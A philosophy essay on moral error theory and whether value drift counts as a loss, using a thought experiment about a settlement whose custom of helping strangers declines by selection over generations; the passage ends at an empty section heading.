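# Moral error theory and whether value drift can be a loss

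## Moral error theory, value drift and a test case

Moral error theory is the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but are never true, because nothing has the properties they ascribe. Someone who says that theft is wrong means to state a fact about theft, just like someone who says that theft is common, but on this view theft has no such property as wrongness. The philosopher J. L. Mackie named the theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). It is usually compared to atheism, since an atheist takes "God loves you" to be a sincere assertion but denies that the world contains what would make it true.

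Value drift is change over time in what a person or a population values, whatever the cause. People who care about the distant future sometimes treat it as a danger, since their descendants may stop caring about the right things. If moral error theory is correct and no moral claim is true, then it isn't true that our descendants' losing our values would be morally bad, though it doesn't obviously follow that nothing would be lost.

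### The two steps of an error theory

Error theories can be about subjects other than morality. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, begins with European explorers in the South Pacific who met the Polynesian concept *tapu*. The word means more than "morally forbidden". It implies a kind of pollution that sits in objects, passes to people by touch, spreads from them like an infection and comes off with ritual washing. An explorer who doesn't believe in such pollution has to conclude that no statement of the form "this is tapu" is true, even if the islanders use the word fluently and agree about where it applies. He can still grant that the concept serves them well, and he may decide not to mention the mistake. If he sailed early enough, he may have made the same kind of mistake himself by believing in phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Those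 chemists could point to any flame as an example of phlogiston escaping, even though no such substance exists.

The argument in both cases has two steps. The conceptual step is to establish what speakers commit themselves to when they use a term, namely that a thing is F if and only if it has features P, Q and R. The ontological step is to show that nothing has all three. In the case of phlogiston, speakers were committed to a substance stored in combustible bodies and released when they burn, and no such substance exists.

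The conceptual step is the hardest, because people can hold false beliefs about a thing and still succeed in talking about it. Dines (2023), in *Ethics without errors*, gives the examples of water, which people once took to be an element, and motion, which they once took to be absolute. Nobody concludes that there is no water or that nothing moves. So the error theorist needs a commitment that speakers could not drop while still talking about the same thing. Joyce calls such a commitment non-negotiable and offers a test for it. A foreign population might have a word much like "phlogiston" but deny that the stuff leaves things as they burn. If that denial alone would stop us from translating their word as "phlogiston", the commitment is non-negotiable. Joyce also asks what the talk was for. People talked about witches to pick out women with supernatural powers, so without the powers the talk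 has no use, whereas talk of motion never needed absolute space.

Joyce resists the common formula that all moral claims are *false*, because some failed assertions may be neither true nor false. The standard example is "The present king of France is wise", since there is no such king. "Untrue" covers both kinds of failure. Error theory also allows some sentences containing moral words to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, an error theorist can accept "Augustine believed that stealing pears was wrong", since it reports a belief and leaves open whether the belief is true. Claims about what people value, or valued, can therefore be true even if error theory is correct.

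### Mackie's arguments and Joyce's newer ones

The argument from queerness ("queer" meaning strange) starts from the kind of demand that morality makes. "Go to bed now" gives a hypothetical reason, which depends on what the hearer wants, so the advice lapses if the hearer doesn't care about sleep or anything it would bring. "Don't murder children" purports to give a categorical reason, which applies whatever a person wants, even to a man who enjoys murdering children. Mackie thought that moral claims presuppose categorical demands in the nature of things, and that such demands would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. His examples were Plato's Form of the Good, which draws anyone who grasps it to pursue it, and Samuel Clarke's eighteenth-century idea that a situation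 can have a demand for some action built into it. He added that people would need a special faculty to detect such things, but this objection depends on the first, since people would need a strange faculty only if the properties were strange. Mackie accepted that a stranger's agony gives a bystander a reason to help, whatever the bystander wants, provided that a human institution supports the claim, as the rules of chess support claims about what a player must do. He objected to demands that are supposed to hold independently of any institution.

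Mackie's argument from relativity starts from how much moral views vary and how persistently people disagree about them. For example, he thought it likelier that monogamy arose in some places for ordinary historical reasons, and that approval of it followed, than that monogamous cultures have better access than polygamous ones to the moral facts about marriage. Critics reply either that the disagreement is shallower than it looks because people share underlying principles, or that it is real but realists can explain it just as well. The argument seems to extend to differences over time. If approval follows a way of life, it will change when the way of life changes, even if no one has discovered anything.

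Philosophers dispute both steps of the theory. Some agree that demands built into the universe would be bizarre but deny that moral talk presupposes them, while others accept the presupposition and see nothing bizarre in it. David Lewis thought the first dispute might have no answer, because genuine values would strictly have to meet an impossible condition, but something that falls short might still deserve the name in a looser sense. Philosophers also disagree about what Mackie held. Berker, in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, reads him as neutral on whether one *could* make a moral judgment without presupposing objective value. "Mackie's error theory" is therefore best taken as a label for the standard reading.

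In *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024), Joyce faults both Mackie and his own earlier book for relying too much on one or two master arguments, as Moberger and Olson (2025) report in *How to Argue for the Error Theory*. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, finds three independent arguments in the new book and is persuaded by none. The first, from naturalism, is that moral facts have no place in the world as science describes it. Jaquet answers that this presupposes a world of purely physical facts, and that there are reasons to reject that restriction. The second, from unreliability, is that moral intuitions are too untrustworthy to justify moral beliefs. Jaquet thinks Joyce's grounds for this claim fail. The third, from responsibility, is that moral facts require people to be morally responsible, which they never are. Jaquet doubts both claims, on the grounds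 that some moral facts may not require responsibility and that some form of responsibility exists. Moberger and Olson think Mackie's case against non-natural moral properties is better than Joyce's.

So the theory is a serious but contested position. Its implications for changing values are a separate question, which people who reject the theory can also consider.

### What rival views make of "slavery is wrong"

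Error theory is easy to confuse with other views that deny an objective morality, but these views give different accounts of a sentence such as "slavery is wrong". A traditional moral realist thinks the sentence is true whatever anyone thinks about slavery. A subjectivist, in the narrow sense usual among philosophers, takes it to report the speaker's own attitude, roughly "I disapprove of slavery", so it is true as long as the speaker does disapprove. A relativist thinks its truth depends on the standards of some person or group, so it can be true when one person says it and false when another does. An expressivist denies that it reports anything. In A. J. Ayer's early version, the speaker has in effect said "Slavery!" in a tone of disapproval, though later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn have tried to justify calling the sentence true all the same.

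The error theorist agrees with the realist that "Slavery is wrong" attributes a property, wrongness, to slavery. But the error theorist holds that nothing has this property, so the sentence is untrue. Reading "wrong" as "wrong by our standards" does not make it true either, because, as the encyclopedia entry *Error theory* points out, the error theorist denies that any moral facts, objective or non-objective, make moral judgments true. When values change, a relativist can call the change a deterioration from the standpoint of those who held the old values, though it may be progress from the standpoint of those who hold the new. An error theorist cannot make even this relative judgment in moral terms.

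Moral error theory does not make slavery acceptable. In ordinary conversation, "slavery is not wrong" implies that slavery is permissible, which is why it sounds monstrous. An error theorist who says it does not imply this, because permissibility is also a moral property and the theory holds that nothing has moral properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that critics who treat the denial of wrongness as permission are carrying an everyday implication into a discussion where it no longer holds. Some philosophers extend the error beyond morality to every claim about reasons and value, which is a much more drastic position. The question of what people who accept the theory should do with their moral vocabulary is called the now-what problem.

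### Value drift and lock-in

Values have already drifted a good deal. *Future value change* (Hopster 2022) lists some cases from Western societies. People now judge carbon emissions in moral terms and have largely stopped judging homosexuality that way. Birth outside marriage was a serious moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and is hardly one today. Sustainability became a widely endorsed value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy shifted from a mainly physical notion to one about information.

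As these cases suggest, drift involves more than replacing one value with another. Hopster uses a list from the philosopher John Danaher of what a moral outlook specifies: which things are good, who counts morally, which goods take priority, and how to distribute them. Any of these can change, so a society might still value kindness but come to think it owes kindness to fewer others. Hopster adds that people can come to treat a moral matter as more or less objective.

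How values change may affect whether the change looks like a loss. In change by reflection, people examine their own values, notice a conflict or learn a fact, and revise. In change by persuasion, somebody else changes their values through argument, example or, less honourably, propaganda. In change by selection, nobody has to change their mind. People with one set of values leave more successors than people with another, for example by raising more children or attracting more recruits, and the mix of values in the population shifts. Real episodes presumably combine these. Hopster takes seriously the idea that moral norms are often responses to the problems of living together, in which case circumstances cause much of the change and argument causes less of it.

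Lock-in, the opposite of drift, fixes one set of values so that later change becomes very unlikely. A founder who feared drift might write a duty into a charter that no one can amend, drill it into every child and expel anyone who questions it. If that worked, it would also prevent changes that the founder might have welcomed after more thought. Drift can make people wiser by their own present standards, so someone who fears some changes in values may well want others.

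### The settlement

Here is a case with the usual grounds for complaint removed. In a certain settlement, 99% of the members help strangers at some cost to themselves. Children take after their parents, and the cost means that helpers leave slightly fewer successors than non-helpers do. As a result the odds of helpers to non-helpers, which start at 99 to 1, fall by 2% each generation. After n generations they stand at

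99 × 0.98ⁿ

and the share of members who help is those odds divided by one plus those odds. Helpers are half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens when n = ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.98 = 4.595 ÷ 0.0202, or about 227 generations. They are down to 1% when the odds reach 1 to 99. That takes twice as long, about 455 generations. At 25 years to a generation, the halfway point comes after some 5,700 years and the 1% point after some 11,400.

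| Generation | Helpers per non-helper | Share who help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% |
| 1 | 97.02 | 98.98% |
| 100 | 13.1 | 92.9% |
| 227 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 300 | 0.23 | 18.8% |
| 455 | 0.010 | 1.0% |

No generation would notice much change. The share of helpers in the settlement falls by two hundredths of a percentage point in the first generation, and by only half a point per generation at its fastest, around the halfway mark. Nobody forces or deceives anyone, and nobody has to abandon a value, since every helper can remain one for life. The later members are content and do not miss the custom. But the founders wanted help for strangers to continue, and by generation 455 it has almost stopped.

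The change in the settlement could be a loss in four senses. It is a moral loss if the later settlement is morally worse than the earlier one, regardless of who judges it. Most people would give this answer, and moral error theory threatens it most directly. It is a personal loss if the outcome is worse for some particular individual. The founders are long dead and the later members are doing well, so the obvious candidates are the strangers who now go without help. It is a loss by someone's lights if the outcome goes against what that person values. The founders have plainly suffered this kind of loss, if the dead can suffer anything, and an error theorist can say so because it is a fact about what the founders wanted. Finally, it is a functional loss if a practice has stopped doing what it did for the people who relied on it. Mackie's remark about institutions is relevant here. The founders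 had a custom that let them say to one another, truly enough within the custom, that a stranger's pain was a reason to help. Their descendants scarcely have that custom any more and don't miss it.

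## Why value drift cannot be a moral loss if all moral claims are false

In the settlement, some of the four kinds of loss can occur without the others. Travellers suffer the personal loss. When 99% of members helped strangers, a traveller who broke a leg on the road could expect help from the first member to pass. In generation 455, when 1% help, about a hundred members would pass on average before one stopped. That looks worse for the traveller, though some error theorists doubt that anything can be worse for anyone. The members who walk on are better off, since they avoid the trouble of stopping.

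The drift is a loss by the founders' standards, but a later member who thinks it foolish to spend effort on outsiders can call it a gain by his. Both can be right, because they are reporting facts about different people. A loss by someone's standards also does not require a victim. Suppose a neighbouring town opens a hospital and fetches every injured traveller within the hour. No traveller is then worse off because of the drift, but founders who wanted their own descendants to stop and help would still not have got what they wanted.

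There can be functional loss even if nothing is worth caring about for its own sake. Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, gives the example of forks, some of which would still be better *as forks* in a world where nothing had that sort of value. In the settlement, the custom dwindles along with the people who relied on it, so by the end it is hard to say whose needs it has failed to meet.

That leaves moral loss, which is not relative to a traveller, a founder or a custom.

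### The argument and its premises

The argument that error theory rules out moral loss is short:

1. If the drift is a moral loss, then it is true that the later settlement is morally worse than the earlier one.
2. No claim that one outcome is morally worse than another is true.
3. So the drift is not a moral loss.

The conclusion follows from the premises however the values changed. The argument would be equally valid if an invader had used violence to make the settlement abandon the custom within a week.

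An error theorist can agree that the settlement has lost most of its morality of helping, just as an atheist can agree that a country has lost its religion without thinking that it has lost God's favour. Someone might object to premise 1 that losing a morality is itself a moral loss, whatever is true about better and worse. But it is a moral loss only if the settlement is morally worse without that morality, and premise 1 applies to that claim.

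Premise 2 requires more than the claim that there are no moral duties. Mackie objected to categorical reasons, and "you must stop and help" clearly implies that there is one. "The earlier settlement was better" isn't an instruction, so perhaps an error theorist about duty could accept that some outcomes are better than others. Cowie (2023), in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, takes the theory to cover such comparisons too, and exempts only claims that something is good of its kind, such as a good car or a good bank.

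Kahane's account of value suggests why the extension is natural. He holds that if something has value as an end, there are reasons to value it, for instance by promoting or respecting it. So if the earlier settlement really was better, a later member who cares nothing for travellers still has some reason to prefer it, which is again a categorical reason. An opponent could deny that value gives people reasons. But then the later settlement could be morally worse without anyone having any reason to mind, which is hardly what people fear about value drift.

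So premise 2 is about as secure as moral error theory itself. Realists and relativists will reject it.

### Drift is not a moral gain, and lock-in is not a moral loss

"The later settlement is morally better" is also a moral comparison, so it is untrue for the same reason as "the later settlement is morally worse". "The two settlements are morally equal" is untrue for that reason too, so an error theorist can't call the drift morally neutral if "neutral" means that the two are equally good. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, similarly argues that people who believe there are no moral values have no moral standards by which to judge that progress has occurred. This applies even to the abolition of slavery, which several writers on the subject treat as too obvious a case of moral progress to need an argument.

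The same reasoning applies to lock-in. Suppose the founders foresee the drift and use an unamendable charter to lock in the duty to help. A critic may object that they had no right to decide for people not yet born, or that they have closed off moral improvements later generations might have made. On error theory, neither objection is true. Nor is it true that the founders were entitled to lock in the duty, or that they owed it to future travellers to do so.

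Because of this symmetry, error theory doesn't favor letting values drift. It implies that drift isn't morally bad, but calling attempts to stop it "high-handed" is also a moral criticism, which error theory supports no more than it supports the founders' alarm. An error theorist must therefore choose between drift and lock-in on non-moral grounds.

People who think about the very long run sometimes worry that our descendants might be content and fully approve of how they live, yet be so wrong about what is valuable that their world contains only a small fraction of the value it could have had. This resembles value drift, but it is a moral loss only if there is some moral truth for our descendants to get wrong. If error theory is correct, their moral beliefs and ours are all mistaken. We can restate the worry without moral realism, as the fear that the future will fall short of what we would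 want after long reflection, but the loss is then a loss by our own standards.

Drift can replace one set of moral errors with another without changing the total number. Suppose the settlement always has 1,000 members, each helper believes that members have a duty to help strangers, and each non-helper believes that members have a moral right to walk past. On error theory, both beliefs are untrue because both ascribe moral properties. In generation 0, 990 members mistakenly believe in the duty and 10 mistakenly believe in the right. In generation 455, 10 believe in the duty and 990 believe in the right, so 1,000 members are still mistaken.

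Suppose instead that non-helpers have no moral beliefs about strangers. Then the number of false beliefs falls from 990 to 10. Someone who cares only about holding fewer false beliefs would call the drift an improvement. It still isn't a moral gain, and it is a strange sort of intellectual progress, since nobody discovered anything and the false belief declined only because the people who held it had slightly fewer successors.

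### If drift is not wrong, is it permissible?

So far the argument has treated both "drift is wrong" and "drift is permissible" as untrue, which raises a logical puzzle about whether this is consistent.

Suppose that all moral claims are false. Then "the drift is wrong" is false, so its negation, "the drift is not wrong", is true. But the negation also looks like a moral claim. If it is, then at least one moral claim is true, which contradicts the supposition. Harrop (2016) argues that Mackie's view does imply a contradiction and is therefore false. Pigden, in *Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem*, calls this the Doppelganger Problem and answers it by reformulating the theory. According to the blog post *the absence of moral properties* (2016), he suggests that all *non-negative* moral judgments are false. "The drift is not wrong" can then be true without contradicting the theory,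 because it only denies that the drift has the property of wrongness.

This deals with the contradiction but not with the problem about "permissible". On the usual principle, which philosophers call duality, an act is permissible exactly when it is not wrong. So if it is true that letting the drift happen is not wrong, it seems to follow that it is permissible. "Permissible" isn't negative in form, so Pigden's restriction alone doesn't obviously block this inference.

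Jonas Olson replies in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) that the step is suggested in conversation but doesn't follow logically, like the step from "slavery is not wrong" to "slavery is permissible". If I say that some of the guests have left, you will gather that others are still here, but I can add "in fact they all have" without contradicting myself. An error theorist who says that the drift isn't wrong can likewise add "and it isn't permissible either". Critics will say that this addition, unlike the one about the guests, sounds contradictory. A comparison with a stone may help. An adult man who isn't married is a bachelor, but no one concludes that a stone is a bachelor because it isn't married.

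Cowie mentions two other ways out. One is to count duality as a very abstract moral claim, so that it is untrue like the rest and error theorists needn't reason with it. This is neat, but it may look like cheating to anyone who thought duality was part of what "wrong" and "permissible" mean. The other is to say that moral claims are neither true nor false because something they presuppose is missing, as with "the present king of France is wise". Then calling an act "wrong" and calling it "permissible" both lack a truth value, and the error theorist needn't reject duality.

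Cowie doesn't choose between these solutions, because he thinks there must be some solution. Following Bart Streumer and Daniel Wodak, he compares moral claims to claims about spiritual purity. If whatever is not spiritually pure is spiritually impure, the same logic would show that no one can consistently deny that things have either property. But many people reasonably deny that anything is spiritually pure or impure.

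Christine Tiefensee gives a more technical version of the puzzle. In Angelika Kratzer's standard theory of words like "ought" and "may", the context of a conversation supplies a ranking of possible worlds. Roughly, something is obligatory if it happens in all the top-ranked worlds and permissible if it happens in at least one of them. *Formulating moral error theory* reduces Tiefensee's challenge to a dilemma about which ranking the error theorist has in mind, since either option makes true a claim that an error theorist has to deny. If the ranking treats all worlds as equal, then every world is at the top and "everything is morally permissible" is true. If it puts some worlds above others, then "something is morally wrong" is true.

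The analogy with purity doesn't remove this difficulty, since an error theorist still has to explain what moral words mean. Perhaps the explanation should be that moral talk presupposes a ranking with authority over everyone, and that moral sentences fail to be true without one. The puzzle doesn't make the drift a moral loss, because if all worlds are level, the settlement with helpers ranks no higher than the settlement without them. In that case, the error theorist would have to give up the claim that drift isn't permissible, and say that drift and lock-in are both permissible.

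### Whether the founders should stop caring

Mackie separated first-order moral views, about which acts are right or wrong, from second-order views, about what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. He thought the two were independent. Someone could hold strong, conventional first-order views while thinking they were only attitudes and policies that he shared with others, and someone else could reject conventional morality altogether because he thought it objectively evil.

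So a founder who becomes an error theorist needn't start to like the drift. She can still hate the idea of travellers lying unaided on the road and work against it. But the independence of first-order and second-order views holds better for attitudes than for beliefs. If she believes that the drift is morally wrong, her second-order view implies that this belief is untrue, so she can't treat the two as independent.

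Simon Blackburn based an objection on Mackie's calm. He argued that if we would moralise exactly as before after learning that morality rests on an error, then perhaps our moral talk never contained the error. Kahane disagrees, and gives the example of a man who becomes convinced that other people have no minds but decides to keep treating them as he always has. His decision doesn't show that ordinary talk about other people never presupposed that they have minds.

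Kahane's subject is nihilism, a much broader view than moral error theory. By nihilism he means the view that nothing has value as an end and that nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything. He points out that error theorists who restrict their claims to morality are not nihilists in this sense.

Kahane thinks that despair at the truth of nihilism is confused. If nothing is good or bad, then it can't be bad that nothing is good or bad. The world hasn't lost any value either, because it never had any. Similarly, a founder who accepted nihilism could not consistently mourn the value that the later settlement lacks after its values drift, because on her view the earlier settlement lacked it too. But she would also have no reason to cheer up or to carry on as usual. Mackie wrote that the absence of objective values is no good reason to give up our subjective concerns. Kahane objects that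 if there are no reasons at all, there is no reason to keep those concerns either.

Kahane thinks that coming to *believe* nihilism would probably change what a person cares about, though many philosophers have assumed that a convert would go on much as before. Someone who stops believing in witches also stops believing that Sarah Goode, one of the accused at Salem, was a witch. Likewise, someone who comes to believe that nothing matters should stop believing that suffering matters. People also tend to stop caring about things they have come to think worthless. A keen bird-watcher who suddenly found bird-watching completely pointless would probably give it up. If caring generally depends on evaluative belief in this way, someone who really believed nihilism would lose many of her concerns, perhaps most of them. Kahane expects aversion to pain and hunger to survive, but not commitment to moral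 principles and long-term projects.

If Kahane is right, belief in nihilism itself causes value drift, potentially very fast. A persuasive nihilist teacher might cause the settlement to lose half its helpers in one generation, where selection took 227. But the prediction rests on general observations about how belief and concern are connected, and Kahane admits that the details are partly an empirical question. He also mentions patients who became almost completely inert after brain damage, but only to show that people can be conscious and yet care about nothing. He doesn't claim that philosophy would do this to anyone.

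The prediction is also weaker for people who are error theorists only about morality, because they can still believe that some things are worth having and that people have non-moral reasons to act. A founder who stops for travellers because she thinks it is her duty may well stop less often once she thinks there are no duties, but one who stops because she can't bear to hear someone scream still has the same motive.

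All this concerns the effects of believing in nihilism. Hazlett, in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, raises the separate question of whether it would be irrational to care about anything while believing that nothing matters. He argues that the problem arises because desire is a kind of evaluation, so desires can be irrational, as beliefs can. If desires were mere urges, as followers of David Hume tend to think, a nihilist could have them without inconsistency.

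Kahane ends with a version of Pascal's wager. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter whether anyone wrongly believes that things do. If some things matter, wrongly believing that nothing does could be disastrous, because people would stop responding to what matters. So we have practical reasons to avoid believing in nihilism, and even to avoid finding out whether it is true. He grants that we have these reasons only if nihilism is false, so the wager is not evidence against nihilism. It also doesn't fully apply to moral error theory, because a false moral belief could still do someone non-moral harm if that theory is true.

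### Drift towards cruelty

The settlement drifted from helping strangers to ignoring them. In a more extreme case, selection favours people who enjoy hurting strangers, until 99% of members torture any traveller they catch. Error theory still implies that this change is not a moral loss. Many people will think this result refutes the theory.

The claim that the cruel settlement is not morally worse is consistent with the rest of error theory, but it conflicts with something that nearly everyone believes more firmly than any premise about categorical reasons. Objectors argue that when an argument leads to a conclusion like this, it is more reasonable to give up a premise. Cowie calls this the fundamental challenge for error theorists, and gives the example that on their theory it is not true that the Holocaust was morally problematic. He accepts that this is troubling, and doubts that explaining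 where our moral convictions came from helps, since he has never met anyone who dropped the objection after hearing such an explanation.

Cowie replies that every other view of morality has troubling consequences too. He argues that once we accept that some moral claims are true, we have to accept some horrible ones to resolve the puzzles of moral philosophy. Most people think it right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a bystander in front of it to save the five. According to Cowie, the principle that best fits these verdicts gives great weight to whether the death is a causal means to the rescue or just the other side of the same act, a distinction that doesn't seem to deserve that weight. The alternative is to give up the verdicts and accept that it is right to push the bystander.

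Comparisons of whole outcomes raise similar problems. Larry Temkin imagines starting with a day of torture and repeatedly making the pain slightly milder but many times longer. Each step seems to make things worse. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, a mosquito bite that itches for long enough is worse than the day of torture, which seems absurd. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several principles about better and worse populations are jointly inconsistent, though each looks hard to deny. One of them is roughly that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other, other things being equal.

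Cowie argues that only an error theorist can reject every horn of these dilemmas, because every horn ascribes moral properties to something. An error theorist denies that the Holocaust was wrong but doesn't accept that it was all right. A realist may have to accept that we should push the bystander, and Cowie thinks that accepting a horrible claim is worse than rejecting a decent one. He also thinks that counting a theory's odd consequences isn't enough to judge it. A theory on which cottage cheese, cream cheese and burger cheese aren't really cheese has three odd consequences, but it is better than a theory whose only odd consequence is that the moon is cheese. He concludes only that error theory doesn't do so much worse than realism that we should dismiss it, not that it does better.

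Kahn (2025), in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, rejects even this modest claim. He argues that Cowie makes a logical mistake. Someone who denies that all swans are white only has to accept that *some* swan isn't, but Cowie has Temkin's opponents accept something closer to the claim that no swan is. If the stronger claim follows from the other principles in the puzzle, Kahn replies, we should doubt those principles, which are very abstract. More importantly, he thinks Cowie has compared the wrong things. Ordinary people have firm views about the Holocaust but not about ranking populations, and they would probably need to hear one of Arrhenius's principles more than once to understand it.

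Kahn then argues that error theory is worse off even if the puzzles are as bad as Cowie says. An error theorist must reject every moral claim, including any that a realist must reject. A realist might have to accept that pushing the bystander is permissible, but an error theorist has to accept that it is not true that pushing him is impermissible, which Kahn finds just as counterintuitive. Unlike a realist, an error theorist must also accept that it is not true that the Holocaust was morally problematic.

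The argument about pushing the bystander depends on the permissibility puzzle. "It is not the case that this is impermissible" is as shocking as "this is permissible" only if the two claims are roughly equivalent, and error theorists deny that they are. Kahn's point about the Holocaust doesn't need that assumption, and it also applies to the cruel settlement. People don't need a theory of population ethics to think that a community of torturers is worse than a community of helpers. Cowie's puzzles may show that realists have problems too, but they don't make this consequence of error theory easier to accept.

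Kahn leaves open whether error theory's advantages elsewhere could outweigh this disadvantage. An error theorist who thinks they do can still say of the cruel settlement that the travellers are in agony, that the founders would have been appalled, and that anyone who cares about the travellers will want to stop the cruelty.

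## Value drift as the frustration of present preferences

An error theorist can't call the drift in the settlement morally bad, but she can say that it frustrated the founders' preferences. That claim requires only two ordinary facts, that the founders wanted one thing and that something else happened later.

### When drift frustrates a preference

A preference can be frustrated without anyone noticing or feeling frustrated. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines someone whose strongest desire is to solve a certain scientific problem. If he wrongly believes for the rest of his life that he has solved it, he feels just as he would if he had, but his desire is unfulfilled. Similarly, a founder can die confident that her descendants will always stop for travellers. If they later don't, the drift has frustrated her preference, whether or not this harms her.

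How soon the drift frustrates a preference depends on what the person wanted. Suppose one founder wants an injured traveller to have a better than even chance of getting help from the first member who passes. The drift frustrates her preference in generation 228, when the share of helpers first falls below half. Another founder wants a better than even chance that at least one of the first ten who pass will help. If each passer-by is a random member, only about 6.7% of members need to be helpers, since the chance that none of the ten helps is then 0.933 to the tenth power, or about a half. The share doesn't fall below 6.7% until generation 358. Both founders might have said that they wanted people to go on stopping for strangers, but the drift frustrates the first founder's preference some 3,250 years before the second's.

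Wanting strangers to get help also differs from wanting later people to be helpers. In the case of the hospital in the neighbouring town, the drift frustrates only the wish for descendants who help. Drift in some other value could frustrate only the wish for strangers to get help. Suppose the members stay eager to help, but over the generations they come to find it disgraceful to touch a wound, until nobody knows how to set a bone. They sit with an injured traveller and hold his hand, but he dies. The founders have the kind descendants they wanted, but travellers no longer get the help they need. So a founder who says she is afraid that "our values" will disappear hasn't specified which loss she fears.

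### Preferences that lapse

Some preferences lapse without being frustrated. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises. I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. If so, and I'm sleepy at moonrise and go to bed, I haven't missed anything I wanted. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence.

This is awkward for the usual view of desire, on which a desire relates a person to one state of affairs. That state either comes about or doesn't, so every desire should end up satisfied or frustrated. According to the blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley solve this by giving every desire both an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled. For example, a child's desire that Santa have a nice Christmas is cancelled because Santa doesn't exist. Ordinary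 unconditional desires have a condition that always holds.

Many desires aren't conditional on their own persistence. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed even if he has forgotten her by then. Desires about what happens after one's death are even clearer cases. Someone who believes that death is the end can still want Venice to survive him, and that desire can't be conditional on his still having it then.

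If the founders expect to be dead in the distant future and to want nothing then, their preferences about it therefore can't be conditional on those preferences persisting. But they can be conditional on what later people want. A farmer may hope that his daughter will take over the farm if she wants to when she grows up. If she wants to be a sailor instead, his hope lapses. This can happen without any change in his own desires, even after he is dead. A founder can likewise hope that her descendants will go on helping travellers if they still want to.

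This differs from wanting two things at once. Another farmer wants his daughter to take over the farm *and* to want to. If she becomes a sailor, she frustrates his desire, because he wanted her to love farming and she doesn't. The two desires are easy to confuse because both farmers might say "I'd only want her to do it if she wanted to."

Liz Harman suggests that many desires that look conditional are unconditional ones that people haven't thought through. A boy who wants to be a fireman when he grows up may take it for granted that he will still want to be one. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) replies that treating the desire as conditional neatly explains why the grown man is no worse off for having become something else, and doubts that Harman's alternative explains anything comparable. The same question arises for a founder who has never imagined that her descendants might stop caring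 about travellers. If we described the drift to her and asked whether she would want travellers to get help even then, she might not know. In that case, there may be no fact about whether the drift frustrates her preference or cancels it.

### Counting the founders and their successors

Suppose the settlement has 1,000 founders. Nearly all of them help strangers, but they may disagree about how people should act more than 11,000 years later. Of the founders, 600 want travellers to be helped at that time, whatever the people alive then want. Another 300 want this only if those people still want it too, and 100 don't care. The drift continues until no helpers are left. By then the settlement has grown to 10,000 people, who all want to walk past travellers and do so.

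The drift frustrates the preferences of 600 founders. The preferences of 300 founders don't apply, because the later people don't want travellers to get help. All 10,000 later people get what they want. The table compares this with two futures in which the founders lock in the custom. In one, they raise descendants who want to help. In the other, their charter forces unwilling descendants to help.

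| Future | Founders satisfied | Founders frustrated | Founders whose preference lapses | Later people satisfied | Later people frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0 | 600 | 300 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Lock-in, willing descendants | 900 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Lock-in, unwilling descendants | 600 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 10,000 |

If every preference counts equally, drift looks good because it satisfies 10,000 preferences and frustrates 600. Lock-in with willing descendants looks better, because it satisfies everyone who has a preference that applies. Drift beats lock-in by this measure only if the descendants resent helping. The founders' choice affects what later people will want, so the founders can't decide simply by asking what later people want.

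The result also depends on how one counts. If the 300 founders really wanted two things at once, like the second farmer, the drift frustrates 900 preferences rather than 600. One might also weigh preferences by strength. If each of the 600 founders cared seventeen times as much about travellers as each later person cares about walking past them, the total would be 10,200 for the founders against 10,000 for the later people. That ratio isn't far-fetched, since people can walk past travellers without caring much about doing so. One might instead count only the living, or the share of each generation that gets what it wants.

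If error theory is true, there is no moral fact about which of these counts is right, or whether anybody should be counting at all. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of outweighing helps to show what an error theorist can still say. One burden *factually* outweighs another if it is greater, and *morally* outweighs it if we ought to relieve it even if that means not relieving the other. Some philosophers think that even factual comparisons between different people make no sense, but an error theorist can accept them. She may agree that the successors' satisfaction is greater in total than the founders' frustration. But she can't accept the further claim that the founders' frustration therefore ought to give way. Nor can she say that the founders should have priority because they built the settlement, or that the successors should because they have to live in it.

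Each founder can still compare her own preferences, which doesn't require adding anything up across people. Parfit observes that benefits to people we love can compensate us for our burdens, but benefits to total strangers can't. A founder who loves her descendants presumably wants them to be content, and drift satisfies that preference while frustrating her wish for travellers to get help. If she cares more about her descendants' contentment, she can prefer the drift on balance. But there may not be many such founders, because people tend to feel little for descendants 455 generations away.

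A successor might say that the founders' preferences don't count because they are in the past. People often ignore their own past desires. Parfit imagines giving money to save Venice for fifty years, during which his two strongest desires are that the city should survive and that he should be one of its saviours. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If all the desires of his life had equal weight, the old ones might outweigh all his desires in the few years he has left, and he would be irrational to stop giving even though he will never again want to give. Parfit thinks this conclusion would embarrass anyone who holds that reason requires us to be neutral between different times in our lives.

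He may be able to ignore the old desires because he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this explanation plausible for desires that rest on a value judgment or an ideal. But it doesn't help the successor, because the founders never changed their minds. They died as helpers, and people with other values gradually outnumbered their kind. Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* examines a similar argument. It starts from Parfit's view that a desire gives us no reason to act once we have stopped caring about it, and concludes that it doesn't matter whether events after our death go as we wanted. Luper finds that the argument equivocates. Still, the successors may not care what the founders wanted, and error theory gives nobody grounds for telling them they are morally obliged to care.

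### Preferences about one's own later values

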